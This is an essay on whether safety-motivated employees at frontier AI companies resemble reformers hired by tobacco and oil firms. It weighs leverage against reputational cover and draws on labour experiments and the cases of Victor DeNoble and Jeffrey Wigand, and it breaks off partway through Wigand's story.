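# AI companies founded on safety missions and the limits of the tobacco and oil comparison

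## The comparison with tobacco and oil, and three reasons it may fail

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three employ people to make those models less dangerous. In late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 60 research teams looking for threats, building safeguards or studying economic effects, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Many people in such jobs are safety-motivated staff, meaning they joined mainly to reduce the dangers of what the company makes.

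An engineer who has these worries may still receive an offer from one of the companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their careers and money), advises turning the offer down, partly because one more researcher would probably change little. Others reply that somebody has to do the safety work at the companies that build the models. A critic then points out that tobacco firms also hired people to make their products safer. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson gave the biochemist Jeffrey Wigand, later a whistleblower, the task of developing a safe cigarette, as Daly recounts in *How 60 Minutes turned into 30 years of deja vu*. The critic argues that well-meaning insiders changed little at such firms and made their employers look responsible, and that the engineer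 should expect the same.

### Who makes the comparison

AI safety people themselves circulate the oil version as satire. In it, Exxon and Greenpeace are two branches of one "fossil fuel community". Their members go to the same parties and sometimes switch sides, so a bored climate activist might become a coal baron. Something similar is true of AI. Some of the largest safety teams work inside the companies advancing the technology fastest, although many people who worry about AI think the best hope is to slow those companies down. The satire is about the friendship between the two camps and does not accuse either of dishonesty. It came with a concession that the in-house teams do good work, and a warning that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies that can be shamed and let less worried rivals take the lead.

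A harsher version of the oil comparison likens the safety researcher to an environmental manager at BP, who cleans up after spills and keeps toxic chemicals away from workers and neighbours. This work is good, but it also keeps the site in business, weakens the case for regulating BP, and does nothing about the climate damage from burning the oil. Safety research on today's models might likewise fix only local problems. It makes the models easier to sell, and nobody yet knows whether its methods will work on far more capable ones.

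The most detailed tobacco comparison concerns university researchers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare the tobacco industry's funding of science with the technology industry's funding of work on AI and its ethics. They begin in the early 1950s, when the general public learned of the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1954 the tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promised to put people's health above their business, and set up a committee to fund independent scientists' research. Abdalla and Abdalla find four purposes behind such funding: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities do, to steer the questions that scientists ask, and to find academics who would be useful later.

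Abdalla and Abdalla then counted how many tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had taken money from technology companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics or fairness and whose funding sources were known, 19 (58%) had received direct funding from a large technology company. Including graduate fellowships and past employment raises the count to 32. Another 16 ethics researchers did not disclose enough about their funding to be classified. The share among AI faculty in general was also 58% (48 of 83), so the figures give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla do not allege that they did. They think money biases research whether or not anybody intends it to, through repeated contact with people who hold the funder's view of the problem. They also call their analogy imperfect, because most people think technology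 companies have done more good than harm, and because it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show an algorithm's effect on a democracy.

The study is at best indirect evidence about staff, who if anything are likely to face stronger pressure than academics with grants. An academic can look for another funder, but an employee depends on the company for a salary and for access to its models, and usually cannot publish without its consent.

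Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum criticise the staff jobs directly. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, uses "align-washing" to describe how companies might market their safety research to avoid stricter legal requirements and attract more idealistic engineers. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies, and raised the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary profit-maximising firm that had "co-opted" the effective altruism movement into being a lukewarm ally.

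Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made the comparison. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, he warned that AI companies that know of dangers and keep silent about them could end up like the cigarette companies. His charge was harsher by September 2026, when the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying of AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied".

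### Hiding harm and lending cover

Amodei and the forum critics make different claims. Amodei's is that companies know a product is dangerous and hide it. One can test this by comparing what a firm knew with what it told the public. The critics argue that the presence of worried staff makes a company look trustworthy whatever it goes on to do, which could be true even of a company that hides nothing. A firm that often talks about its dangers, as some AI companies do and tobacco companies did not, may depend even more on its worried staff for its reputation. Candour therefore answers the cigarette comparison as Amodei draws it, but not as the critics do.

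Three terms help to keep the claim about staff precise.

*Leverage* is the ability of staff to make a company decide differently than it would have without them. If a safety team asks for a month's delay and the model was going to be a month late anyway, the team has shown no leverage. Staff can also do useful work without leverage. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, told Raemon that even a reckless OpenAI would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, so its information security staff could do good simply by doing what the company wanted. Barnes was also willing to list other safety jobs, even where the staff might lack political power inside the company. His position is coherent, but he isn't claiming that insiders change the company's course.

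*Cover* is the trust that a company gains from outsiders because safety-motivated people work there, whether or not those people have influence. Tobacco provides an unusually literal example, though it involved grant-holders rather than employees. Abdalla and Abdalla relate that jurors in a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi received a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council supported. The scientists on those grants had not asked to vouch for cigarettes, and much of their research was sound, but the industry still gained trust from its association with them.

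*Co-optation* means absorbing potential critics into an organisation so that they lend it legitimacy without changing its course. Roughly, they provide cover but have no leverage, and they might have been effective opponents had they stayed outside. A company can have cover and still listen to its staff, so evidence of cover alone does not prove co-optation. Sincerity doesn't disprove it either. Some of the online argument about AI jobs concerns whether the people who take them are worse than tobacco employees, which is mostly irrelevant because a person's character does not determine whether they provide cover or have leverage.

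### Three differences that could be false

People who worried about AI helped start the leading AI companies, whereas environmentalists did not start the oil companies. This difference, which is apparent in the satire about Exxon and Greenpeace, is the first of three that might make the comparison fail.

*Founding mission and recruitment.* A mission-founded company is one whose founders gave a public purpose, here the safe development of AI, as its reason to exist. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 because, they said, they wanted to develop AI more safely. OpenAI's founders had also written about how much damage AI could do. Cigarette companies, by contrast, were already selling cigarettes at a profit when they, or the reformers they hired, learned what smoking did to people. The argument is that a founding mission gives staff a standard to hold the company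 to and attracts people who care about it. Amodei offers some evidence about recruitment, claiming in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* that many Anthropic employees turned down lucrative offers from Meta because nobody can buy "alignment with the mission".

This is a chief executive's explanation of why staff stayed, and other explanations would also fit. The mission might be marketing, a suspicion Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised with Amodei in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Or it might be genuine at the start and wear away. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Amodei on "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and also reports the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at the company. Sharma wrote of having repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard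 it is to let values govern actions. The difference from tobacco and oil companies is real only if the mission sometimes takes priority over money when the two conflict.

The comparison may fail because AI has not yet caused harm on the scale people fear. Tobacco's reformers arrived when smokers were already dying, whereas the worst outcomes that safety-motivated AI staff have in mind still lie ahead. Their companies therefore do not yet have a catastrophe to conceal. Amodei argued in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, insiders still have a chance to prevent the damage.

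This argument could fail in at least two ways. First, AI already does some harm, and a company might treat that harm much as tobacco firms treated theirs while its staff focus on future risks. Second, even if the harm is still to come, the delay may weaken the insiders' position, because a manager can always postpone a precaution against something nobody has seen. Ellen warns potential whistleblowers not to wait for a reliable sign of extinction risk, since by then it would be too late.

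One argument against the comparison is that AI still has little regulation, so decisions inside the companies matter more, and practices that staff establish there may later become law. The United States had no federal rules on AI safety in February 2026, Rogelberg reported, although 38 states had adopted some transparency or safety measures. President Trump's executive order of 2 June encouraged companies to share models with government auditors but made nothing compulsory, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop a model's release.

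The objection is that companies gain most from cover at this stage. Tobacco firms began paying for research as public opinion turned and legislation threatened, and Abdalla and Abdalla describe technology companies doing the same under similar conditions. Safety teams might help write good rules, but they might also persuade legislators that rules can wait. Meanwhile, an employee who objects to a decision cannot appeal to a regulator with the power to block it.

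### An oil company of 1978 and an oil company of 2020

Much depends on which year of the older industries one picks. By 2020, scientists had measured oil's effects on the climate for decades, and oil companies operated under laws and treaties written with those effects in mind. An AI company in 2026 looks quite different, because most of the feared harm is in the future and most of the law is unwritten. But both things were also true of oil and the climate in 1978. Two of the three differences, prospective harm and young regulation, may simply be features of an industry's early years, and comparing the AI company only with the oil company of 2020 would make them look like lasting differences. The 1978 comparison is the harder test. If scientists inside an oil company had influence while the harm lay ahead and later lost it, then being early did not protect their influence. The founding mission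 is the one difference that does not depend on the date, though it too may count for less as a company grows.

How much anyone can know also depends on when they look. The motives behind the tobacco industry's research programme stayed hidden until litigation uncovered internal documents in 1998, 44 years after the newspaper advertisement. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can describe the tobacco companies' intentions only because of those documents, and that they have nothing comparable for technology companies. Critics who compare a tobacco company's private memos with an AI company's press releases are using different kinds of evidence. Defenders of the AI companies should worry about the same gap, because someone looking at the tobacco research council in 1970 would have seen distinguished scientific advisers and real grants, but not that lawyers usually decided what to fund.

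### Four questions for each case

Telling leverage from cover takes particulars, and four questions bring most of them out.

If insiders asked for something specific, such as delaying a product, publishing a finding or turning down a customer, one can check whether the company did it. A general wish for more safety is too vague to check, because a company can meet it with almost anything.

One test of whether staff influence a company is how much it gives up to grant their requests, since it may grant easy ones for other reasons, such as good publicity. Raemon, who had stopped trusting OpenAI's promises, said that the only reassuring actions would be ones that required a sacrifice and that a company merely trying to lure more people in would be very unlikely to take. This is a sensible standard for other firms too, but it will miss staff who persuade a company early, before the safer choice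 requires much sacrifice.

The best evidence that safety staff changed a company is a decision that went differently because of them and stayed that way. New teams, budgets and policies are weaker evidence until they have altered a decision. Nobody can observe the same company without its safety staff, so assessing their effect often means judging what the company would otherwise have done. Comparing it with a competitor in the same position helps.

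Barnes proposed a practical way for outsiders to check a team's safety work. He would consider dropping a team from the job board if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal moved away from safety. The tobacco research council would have done well on output. In 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of the money had gone to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Barnes's check therefore depends on whether someone outside the company can judge which research is relevant.

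## How a safety mission could strengthen staff or weaken them

When a safety researcher resigns from a company that says it exists to make AI safe, outsiders pay more attention than they would if an engineer left an ordinary software firm. This should give safety-motivated staff more leverage than reformers had at a cigarette company. But the mission may also make staff less willing to resign, which would weaken that leverage because managers have little reason to fear resignations they don't expect.

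### How a mission could add to leverage

Staff can press a company harder when it cannot easily replace them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier AI companies as signs that they are short of talent (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024).

A safety mission probably helps AI companies recruit, so they would lose something by abandoning it. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-collection company and hired part-time workers in 12 American cities. Telling applicants that the work would help underprivileged children raised interest in the job by 26%, while offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised it by 33%. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages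 and Worker Wage Requirements*, found in two online labour markets that people asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility. Data entry is very different from AI research, but a company that attracts people partly through its purpose will presumably have to pay more, or accept weaker applicants, once people stop believing in that purpose.

A public promise also makes it easier for staff to object. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless can quote the company's own words at a meeting, and colleagues can agree without seeming disloyal. This works best when the promise is specific. A company can describe almost any launch as part of developing AI safely, but it will struggle to do so if it skipped a test it had promised in writing to run first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models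 grow more dangerous, contains some specific commitments, although the company has changed several of them.

Managers who joined for the same reasons as an employee may agree that a model needs another month of testing, so the employee often will not need to threaten anything. If the managers refuse, staff who resign can damage the company's reputation with the recruits, customers and legislators who believed in its mission.

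### How a mission could take leverage away

Many safety-motivated staff believe that a less careful rival would take the lead if their own company slowed down, and they may be right. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that this argument is easy to misuse. A company can use it to excuse almost any decision, including a faster release, a questionable investor or a weaker safeguard, and an employee who accepts it every time will never see a reason to leave.

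AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who successfully argues for delay may lose money. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", pay that rewards people for staying and keeps some of them in the job longer than they think right. Tobacco employees could own shares too, but a safety mission adds a respectable reason to keep them, since someone who plans to give the money away can regard a large shareholding as good for the world. However, employees who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign.

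Loyalty makes resignation harder as well. Someone who has friends at the company and sees its success as a moral achievement would lose much more than a salary by leaving. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that staff can change their minds about the risks simply because of those around them. Colleagues may also persuade them with good arguments, and it is hard for staff to tell which has happened.

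Trust in the leaders may do the most damage, because it can keep staff from looking for problems. Few reformers at a cigarette company would have assumed that its chief executive shared their aims. At an AI company whose founders have written at length about catastrophe, staff can reasonably make that assumption, and may then stop checking. Carlsmith had heard that people at Anthropic were overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives. He could not judge this from outside and planned to see for himself. A sympathetic manager can grant an employee's request, but is also better able than an unsympathetic one to talk the employee out of it.

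### An example with invented numbers

The numbers here are illustrative and come from no real company. Suppose that losing a group of safety researchers would cost a firm 10, in whatever units it cares about, and that they have a 0.5 chance of leaving if it goes ahead with a decision they oppose. As a crude measure, their leverage is the cost of losing them multiplied by the chance that they would leave:

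10 × 0.5 = 5

Now give the firm a safety mission. Losing the researchers would embarrass it more, so the cost doubles to 20. But the researchers believe in the firm, think its rivals are worse and own some of its shares, so the chance that they would leave falls to 0.2:

20 × 0.2 = 4

A safety mission can reduce researchers' leverage even when it makes them more valuable to the firm. Suppose it doubles the cost of losing them, from 10 to 20, but divides their chance of leaving over a disputed decision by 2.5, from 0.5 to 0.2. The firm's expected loss from going ahead with the decision then falls from 5 to 4. If the decision were worth 4.5 to the firm, it would back down if it had no mission but go ahead if it had one. With the mission, the researchers would need a 0.25 chance of leaving to have as much leverage as they had without it. More generally, a mission increases their leverage only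 if it multiplies the cost of losing them by more than it divides their chance of leaving.

Managers' estimate of the chance that researchers will resign over a broken commitment matters more than the true chance. Researchers who keep their intention to resign private have no leverage until they go, by which time the company has usually made its decision. They could gain leverage with little effort by saying together, in advance, what would make them leave. Leaving together would also hurt the company more, since it can replace one researcher more easily than a whole team. When nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in November 2023, the board that had dismissed their chief executive agreed within days to his return.

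The formula leaves out persuasion. A manager who delays a model because a researcher found a real fault may never have thought about resignations. The formula also leaves out whistleblowing, which can hurt a company before anybody leaves.

### What hiring safety staff reveals to outsiders

Outsiders can rarely tell how much losing staff would hurt a company or how willing staff are to leave. They mostly see that the company employs safety researchers, which is weak evidence that it takes safety seriously.

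Hiring safety staff is weak evidence that a firm is serious about safety, as a second invented example shows. An observer starts with even odds that a firm is serious rather than seeking cover. If 95% of serious firms and 80% of firms seeking cover would hire safety staff, then hiring them raises the probability that the firm is serious from 50% to only 54%, or 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80). A costly action, such as holding back a profitable model, is stronger evidence if fewer firms seeking cover would take it. If 50% of serious firms but only 10% of firms seeking cover would do so, the probability rises to 83%, or 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.10).

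| What the outsider sees | Likely if serious | Likely if seeking cover | Probability that the firm is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hires safety staff | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| It hires none | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| It makes a costly sacrifice | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| It makes none | 50% | 90% | 36% |

A firm that wants safety staff for its reputation gains little trust by hiring them but would lose a lot by not hiring them. Because such a firm hires them too, the hiring is weak evidence of a firm's motives. Second and third safety teams add little evidence, since a firm that wanted one team for its reputation might well want three.

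The 83% depends heavily on the assumption that few firms seeking cover would make the sacrifice. If the sacrifice also brought good publicity, and 40% of those firms would make it for that reason, the probability would be only 56%. It therefore matters whether a cynical company would have made the same sacrifice. Even good evidence of sincerity is not evidence that staff have leverage, because a sincere company may still ignore them.

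### Selznick's two kinds of co-optation

Critics who describe safety hiring as co-optation are using an idea that the sociologist Philip Selznick set out in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency founded in 1933 to build dams, control floods and develop a poor region. He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking, whether or not they gain any power, to ward off threats to its stability or survival.

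Selznick called it formal co-optation when an organisation gives people visible positions and a share of the responsibility but keeps control. The agency did this with local farmers' associations, which helped to run its programmes. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real influence to people strong enough to obstruct it. The agency let the region's agricultural colleges, and through them the established farm lobby, shape its farm policy. It gained local support in exchange for giving up some of its original aims, including a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

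Safety staff who make a company look responsible but can't influence its decisions fit what Selznick called formal co-optation. In informal co-optation, the newcomers changed the organisation, which is closer to what safety-motivated staff hope for. Selznick thought that organisations would keep informal arrangements quiet, because admitting to them could make the organisation look less legitimate. An outsider who counts safety teams and advisory boards may therefore miss the influence that matters.

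The colleges, however, had money and political allies independent of the agency. To be in a comparable position, safety researchers would need resources of their own, such as savings, other job offers or a public reputation.

### Who accepts work they think is wrong

A mission may also change who applies. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tests whether people with stronger scruples avoid jobs that seem immoral, and what happens to wages if they do.

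The researchers began with Swiss labour data and asked people to rate how immoral industries were. An industry one standard deviation worse on this scale paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on which industries they included and who did the rating. They controlled for workers' age, experience and several other characteristics, but industries differ in many ways that were not in the data. They therefore set up labour markets in a laboratory, where they could change the morality of a job without changing anything else about it.

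In the first experiment, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll at other people's expense. About 28% lied for gain, and Schneider and colleagues classed the rest as having stronger moral concerns. The participants then competed in groups of six for work advising a client. In some groups, the adviser recommended an option that benefited both the client and a UNICEF malaria fund. In others, the adviser had to recommend the one option in ten that hurt both, and state in writing that it was the best. People with stronger moral concerns offered to do this dishonest work 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. The wage settled near 2.9 Swiss francs for the honest work and averaged about 2.6 francs more for the dishonest work.

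Participants might have prevented some harm by refusing, because a job that nobody took produced no bad advice. The second experiment, with 354 people, removed that reason to refuse by having computer workers fill any job that people turned down. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A person who took it could pay 0.2 francs to move less money, so anyone who cared only about the result should have wanted the job.

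People with stronger moral concerns still offered to do the harmful work less often, 79% of the time against 97% for the others. The harmful work paid about half a franc more than equivalent work that helped the gun-safety charity. One participant walked out and gave up the earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. But when they were hired, those with stronger moral concerns did more good. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, they paid for the better outcome in 40% of cases, against 16% for the others. Workers in general also paid more often in the harmful job than in the beneficial one, by 17 percentage points. This surprised Schneider and colleagues, who suggest that the higher wage may explain part of it.

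The results offer some support for the hopeful view of a mission. If scrupulous people avoid a company that seems immoral even when they could reduce harm there, a credible safety mission might bring them in. But the participants reduced harm by spending their own money and could not change the employer's decisions, so the experiment did not measure influence over the employer. They also knew exactly how much harm the job caused. AI staff disagree about how much harm their work causes, and a mission could attract scrupulous people to a harmful company by making it look harmless. High salaries at AI companies don't show that people regard the work as immoral either, since a shortage of skilled researchers would raise pay anyway.

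### Whether a good cause makes people careless

People who feel they have done good sometimes allow themselves to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. Staff at a mission-founded company might likewise examine their own conduct less closely because the cause is good.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists List and Momeni looked for the effect among more than 3,000 online workers they hired for their own transcription business. Dennin's *Does your job help improve the world?* describes the task. Workers received 10% of their pay in advance and had to transcribe slides in German, some of them illegible. They could cheat by keeping the advance without finishing, or by marking readable slides as unreadable. Half of them learned that the firm supported UNICEF. In the 2017 working paper, 20% more workers cheated when the firm advertised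 its good works. The 2021 journal version gives an increase of 24%, from more than 1,500 workers.

List and Momeni also tried paying for the donations out of wages. According to Chicago Booth, cheating rose by 25% when they diverted 5% of the wage and by 53% when they diverted 29%. The workers may have resented the lower pay, so this is poor evidence of moral licensing.

The wording of the message seems to matter a great deal. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the 2017 effect was statistically significant only when workers read that the firm gave "on behalf of all workers". Their own experiment found the opposite effect. They hired people online to make market research calls, without revealing that they owned the phone numbers and could see who had really called. Workers who learned of the employer's good works misreported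 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honour code reduced misreporting by a similar amount, 0.54 calls. Neither made workers less likely to claim bonuses they had not earned.

Neither result is a reliable guide to how AI staff would behave. The participants were doing short jobs for strangers, and List told Dennin that people looking for extra cash online may differ from full-time employees of a socially responsible firm. The misconduct was also against the employer, whereas the worry about AI companies is that staff will go along with the employer too readily. Burbano and Chiles surveyed about 200 full-time American employees and traced the improvement in honesty to a sense of moral obligation. An employee who feels obliged to be honest with a good company might also feel obliged to give it the benefit of the doubt. If so, a mission could improve people's conduct while reducing their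 leverage, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Should a worried researcher take the job?

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, but he could accept working there even if it did not, as long as his own work was good. He accepts that his presence will signal some endorsement, and he wrote partly to make clear how much he intended. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan. He believes that, given current knowledge, a wiser world would not let Anthropic or its competitors build superintelligence.

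One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that this was a full justification for not taking the job. Another, Richard Chappell, thought that Carlsmith and Colbourn simply disagreed about how strong the objections were. Also, few people will read several thousand words of qualifications. Most will know only that a prominent writer on AI risk went to work at Anthropic, so the company gains their trust whatever he wrote.

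He has taken steps to remain independent. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may otherwise write what he likes if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave, and he plans to manage his finances so that he can. These precautions should keep him willing to leave, but they don't make his departure any more damaging to Anthropic. He is wary of any argument for the company that depends on it making large commercial sacrifices for safety.

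Joe Rogero, who wrote the forum post advising engineers to turn such offers down, says "No" to everyone who asks whether to accept one. He argues that a recruit who hoped to steer the company would have to win a senior position, resist its way of thinking, push it to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He is also doubtful about whistleblowing, because companies will probably keep the most sensitive information among senior staff, a known whistleblower rarely gets a second chance, and the danger may never become obvious enough to convince outsiders. He would rather see talented people work on policy or at independent research groups.

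Rogero's argument is most convincing for a junior recruit who acts alone. It applies less to senior staff, or to a group that the company cannot replace. Rogero also observes that anyone good enough to get one of these jobs could do good research elsewhere. That is a reason to go elsewhere, but it also makes a threat to leave more credible. Like Rogero, 80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. The company's first choice will probably do the job better than the next candidate, so refusing it also has some effect.

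Remmelt Ellen, who earlier accused the companies of "align-washing", worries about safety jobs that are close to ceremonial because the research can never catch up with development. Ellen would rather companies left these jobs empty and were openly reckless, so that the public could see what they were doing. Another forum user answered that even a powerless researcher can learn what is going on, keep other engineers in touch with people who worry about the risks, and leave a written record of warnings. Ellen agreed that whistleblowing might justify the jobs, but asked when staff would ever resist if they were not resisting already. Staff could meet this fair challenge by naming in advance a company decision that would make them act.

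80,000 Hours has become less hopeful that employees can influence AI companies from within. In 2023, its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages of a job there. The organisation dropped this advantage when it rewrote the guide in 2024. It now advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus. It still thinks that some safety, governance and security jobs are among the most useful available, and it urges people who take them to be willing to leave.

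80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which draws on sources from 2026, tells people already working at AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and mentions dozens of current and former staff who have used theirs. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo also left, and co-wrote the influential forecast *AI 2027*. Leung and Kokotajlo are examples of what people can do after leaving, and the current employees' example is weak evidence of leverage unless the commitments changed what OpenAI did.

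The warning about time is still plausible. If AI models take over more of the research, a company will lose less when a human team walks out. In the invented example, a drop in the company's loss from 20 to 5 would cut the researchers' leverage from 4 to 1, even if they were just as willing to leave.

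## Tobacco scientists hired to make cigarettes less harmful

Decades before AI companies, cigarette makers recruited people who wanted to reduce the harm their product does. In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to help find a substitute for nicotine that would be less harmful to the heart. Jeffrey Wigand joined its competitor Brown & Williamson in 1989, expecting to work on a safer cigarette. Both men took the job at least partly because they hoped to make smoking less dangerous, and both said their companies had encouraged that hope.

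### The position the industry had already taken

The heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to plan a joint response to the growing evidence against cigarettes. They published a newspaper advertisement on 4 January 1954, according to Investigating Power. In it, they promised research, said they put health above business, and stated their belief that cigarettes were not injurious to health. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), a legal study of the companies' internal papers, found that they kept to this position for the next forty years.

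In 1985 lawyers for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds warned that jurors would distrust anyone who testified that smoking did not cause disease. They recommended instead "creating doubt about the validity of the 'it is proven' position", mainly by pointing to anomalies in the research. A company could fund plenty of science under this strategy, but a definite finding by one of its own scientists would undermine it.

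### DeNoble and the nicotine substitute

Nicotine speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. Philip Morris wanted an analogue, a slightly altered nicotine molecule, that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. The company's researchers assumed that people smoked for that rewarding effect. A successful analogue would presumably have made cigarettes no easier to quit, so the project could have benefited customers' health without reducing the company's sales.

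About twenty years later, DeNoble told a federal court in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* that the offer had excited him. A tobacco company was asking him to make its product safer, and he thought the work could do some direct good.

To compare an analogue with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first had to find out whether rats would work for nicotine. They ran a tube into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that started a pump to deliver a dose of nicotine. If the rat pressed the nicotine lever more often, and kept doing so as long as the drug was available, nicotine was what psychologists call a reinforcer.

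Earlier experimenters had used food to get rats to start taking nicotine, which made it hard to tell what the animals wanted. DeNoble's group avoided using food by delivering each dose in 3 or 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed a lever for nicotine alone, and pressed it more often when the dose was smaller. They were pressing for nicotine's effects on the brain. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks those effects, stopped taking nicotine, while rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects elsewhere in the body, continued.

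The 18 rats in the study worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine or amphetamine. DeNoble pointed out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. He told managers at the time that self-administration alone does not prove a drug is addictive. It is one of the main signs, however, and the US government's National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same basic procedure to test whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

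The group looking for a nicotine substitute found one good candidate, 2'-methylnicotine, among several hundred analogues. It seemed not to harm the heart. DeNoble recalled that rats pressed the lever for it as they did for nicotine, but he could not find that result in the old reports he had seen.

Philip Morris kept the laboratory secret. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble could not discuss the details with the company's other researchers. In late 1982 he presented the work to executives in New York. The only executive with a question, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on "rats pressing a lever to get nicotine".

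The company nevertheless let DeNoble submit the self-administration study to the journal *Psychopharmacology* in January 1983. Reviewers accepted it and the journal planned to print it that September, but in July managers told him to withdraw it. By then lawyers were copying the laboratory's files because the industry expected lawsuits.

Managers were happier with two other findings. Rats showed no change in behaviour when they lost their regular nicotine, which the company could use as evidence against addiction. DeNoble says this was the only study managers encouraged him to publish. Executives also liked his discovery that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, had a stronger reinforcing effect together than the sum of their separate effects. They asked him for the most reinforcing ratio and discussed a product for South America. The company had hired DeNoble to make cigarettes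 safer, but he had found a possible way to make them harder to give up. He never learned whether the company used the result.

In November 1983 Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble took to be the president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told the group to expand. On 5 April DeNoble's supervisor praised the group's work, then ordered him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble heard that this was because the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

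DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. After a company lawyer threatened action, DeNoble withdrew the self-administration paper for the second time. The other paper, about where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press.

DeNoble had little further influence until investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted him in early 1994. On 31 March, Henry Waxman, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on health, released the withdrawn paper. Two weeks later the heads of the tobacco companies told the subcommittee under oath that nicotine was not addictive, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony*. DeNoble testified on 28 April, ten years after his laboratory closed.

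Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. It also said that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his studies had appeared in print, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. DeNoble published one paper with the company's permission, in 1981. But company documents, including an annual report and the lawyer's letters, support much of what he told the court about the paper it blocked. The evidence for his conversations with executives is mostly his own memory.

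### Wigand and the safer cigarette

More of Wigand's story depends on his own word, and Brown & Williamson disputed important parts of it. His best-known account is a *60 Minutes* interview. Senator Frank Lautenberg (1996) had the transcript printed in the Congressional Record, in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*.

Wigand had spent nearly 20 years in health care and biotechnology before he took a job in the tobacco industry. He believed that people would keep smoking whatever the rules were, so a less dangerous cigarette could help them. In *The Tobacco Industry and the Safety of Tobacco Use*, a radio interview on Focus 580, he said he also took the job because it paid over $300,000 a year and his wife's parents lived nearby.

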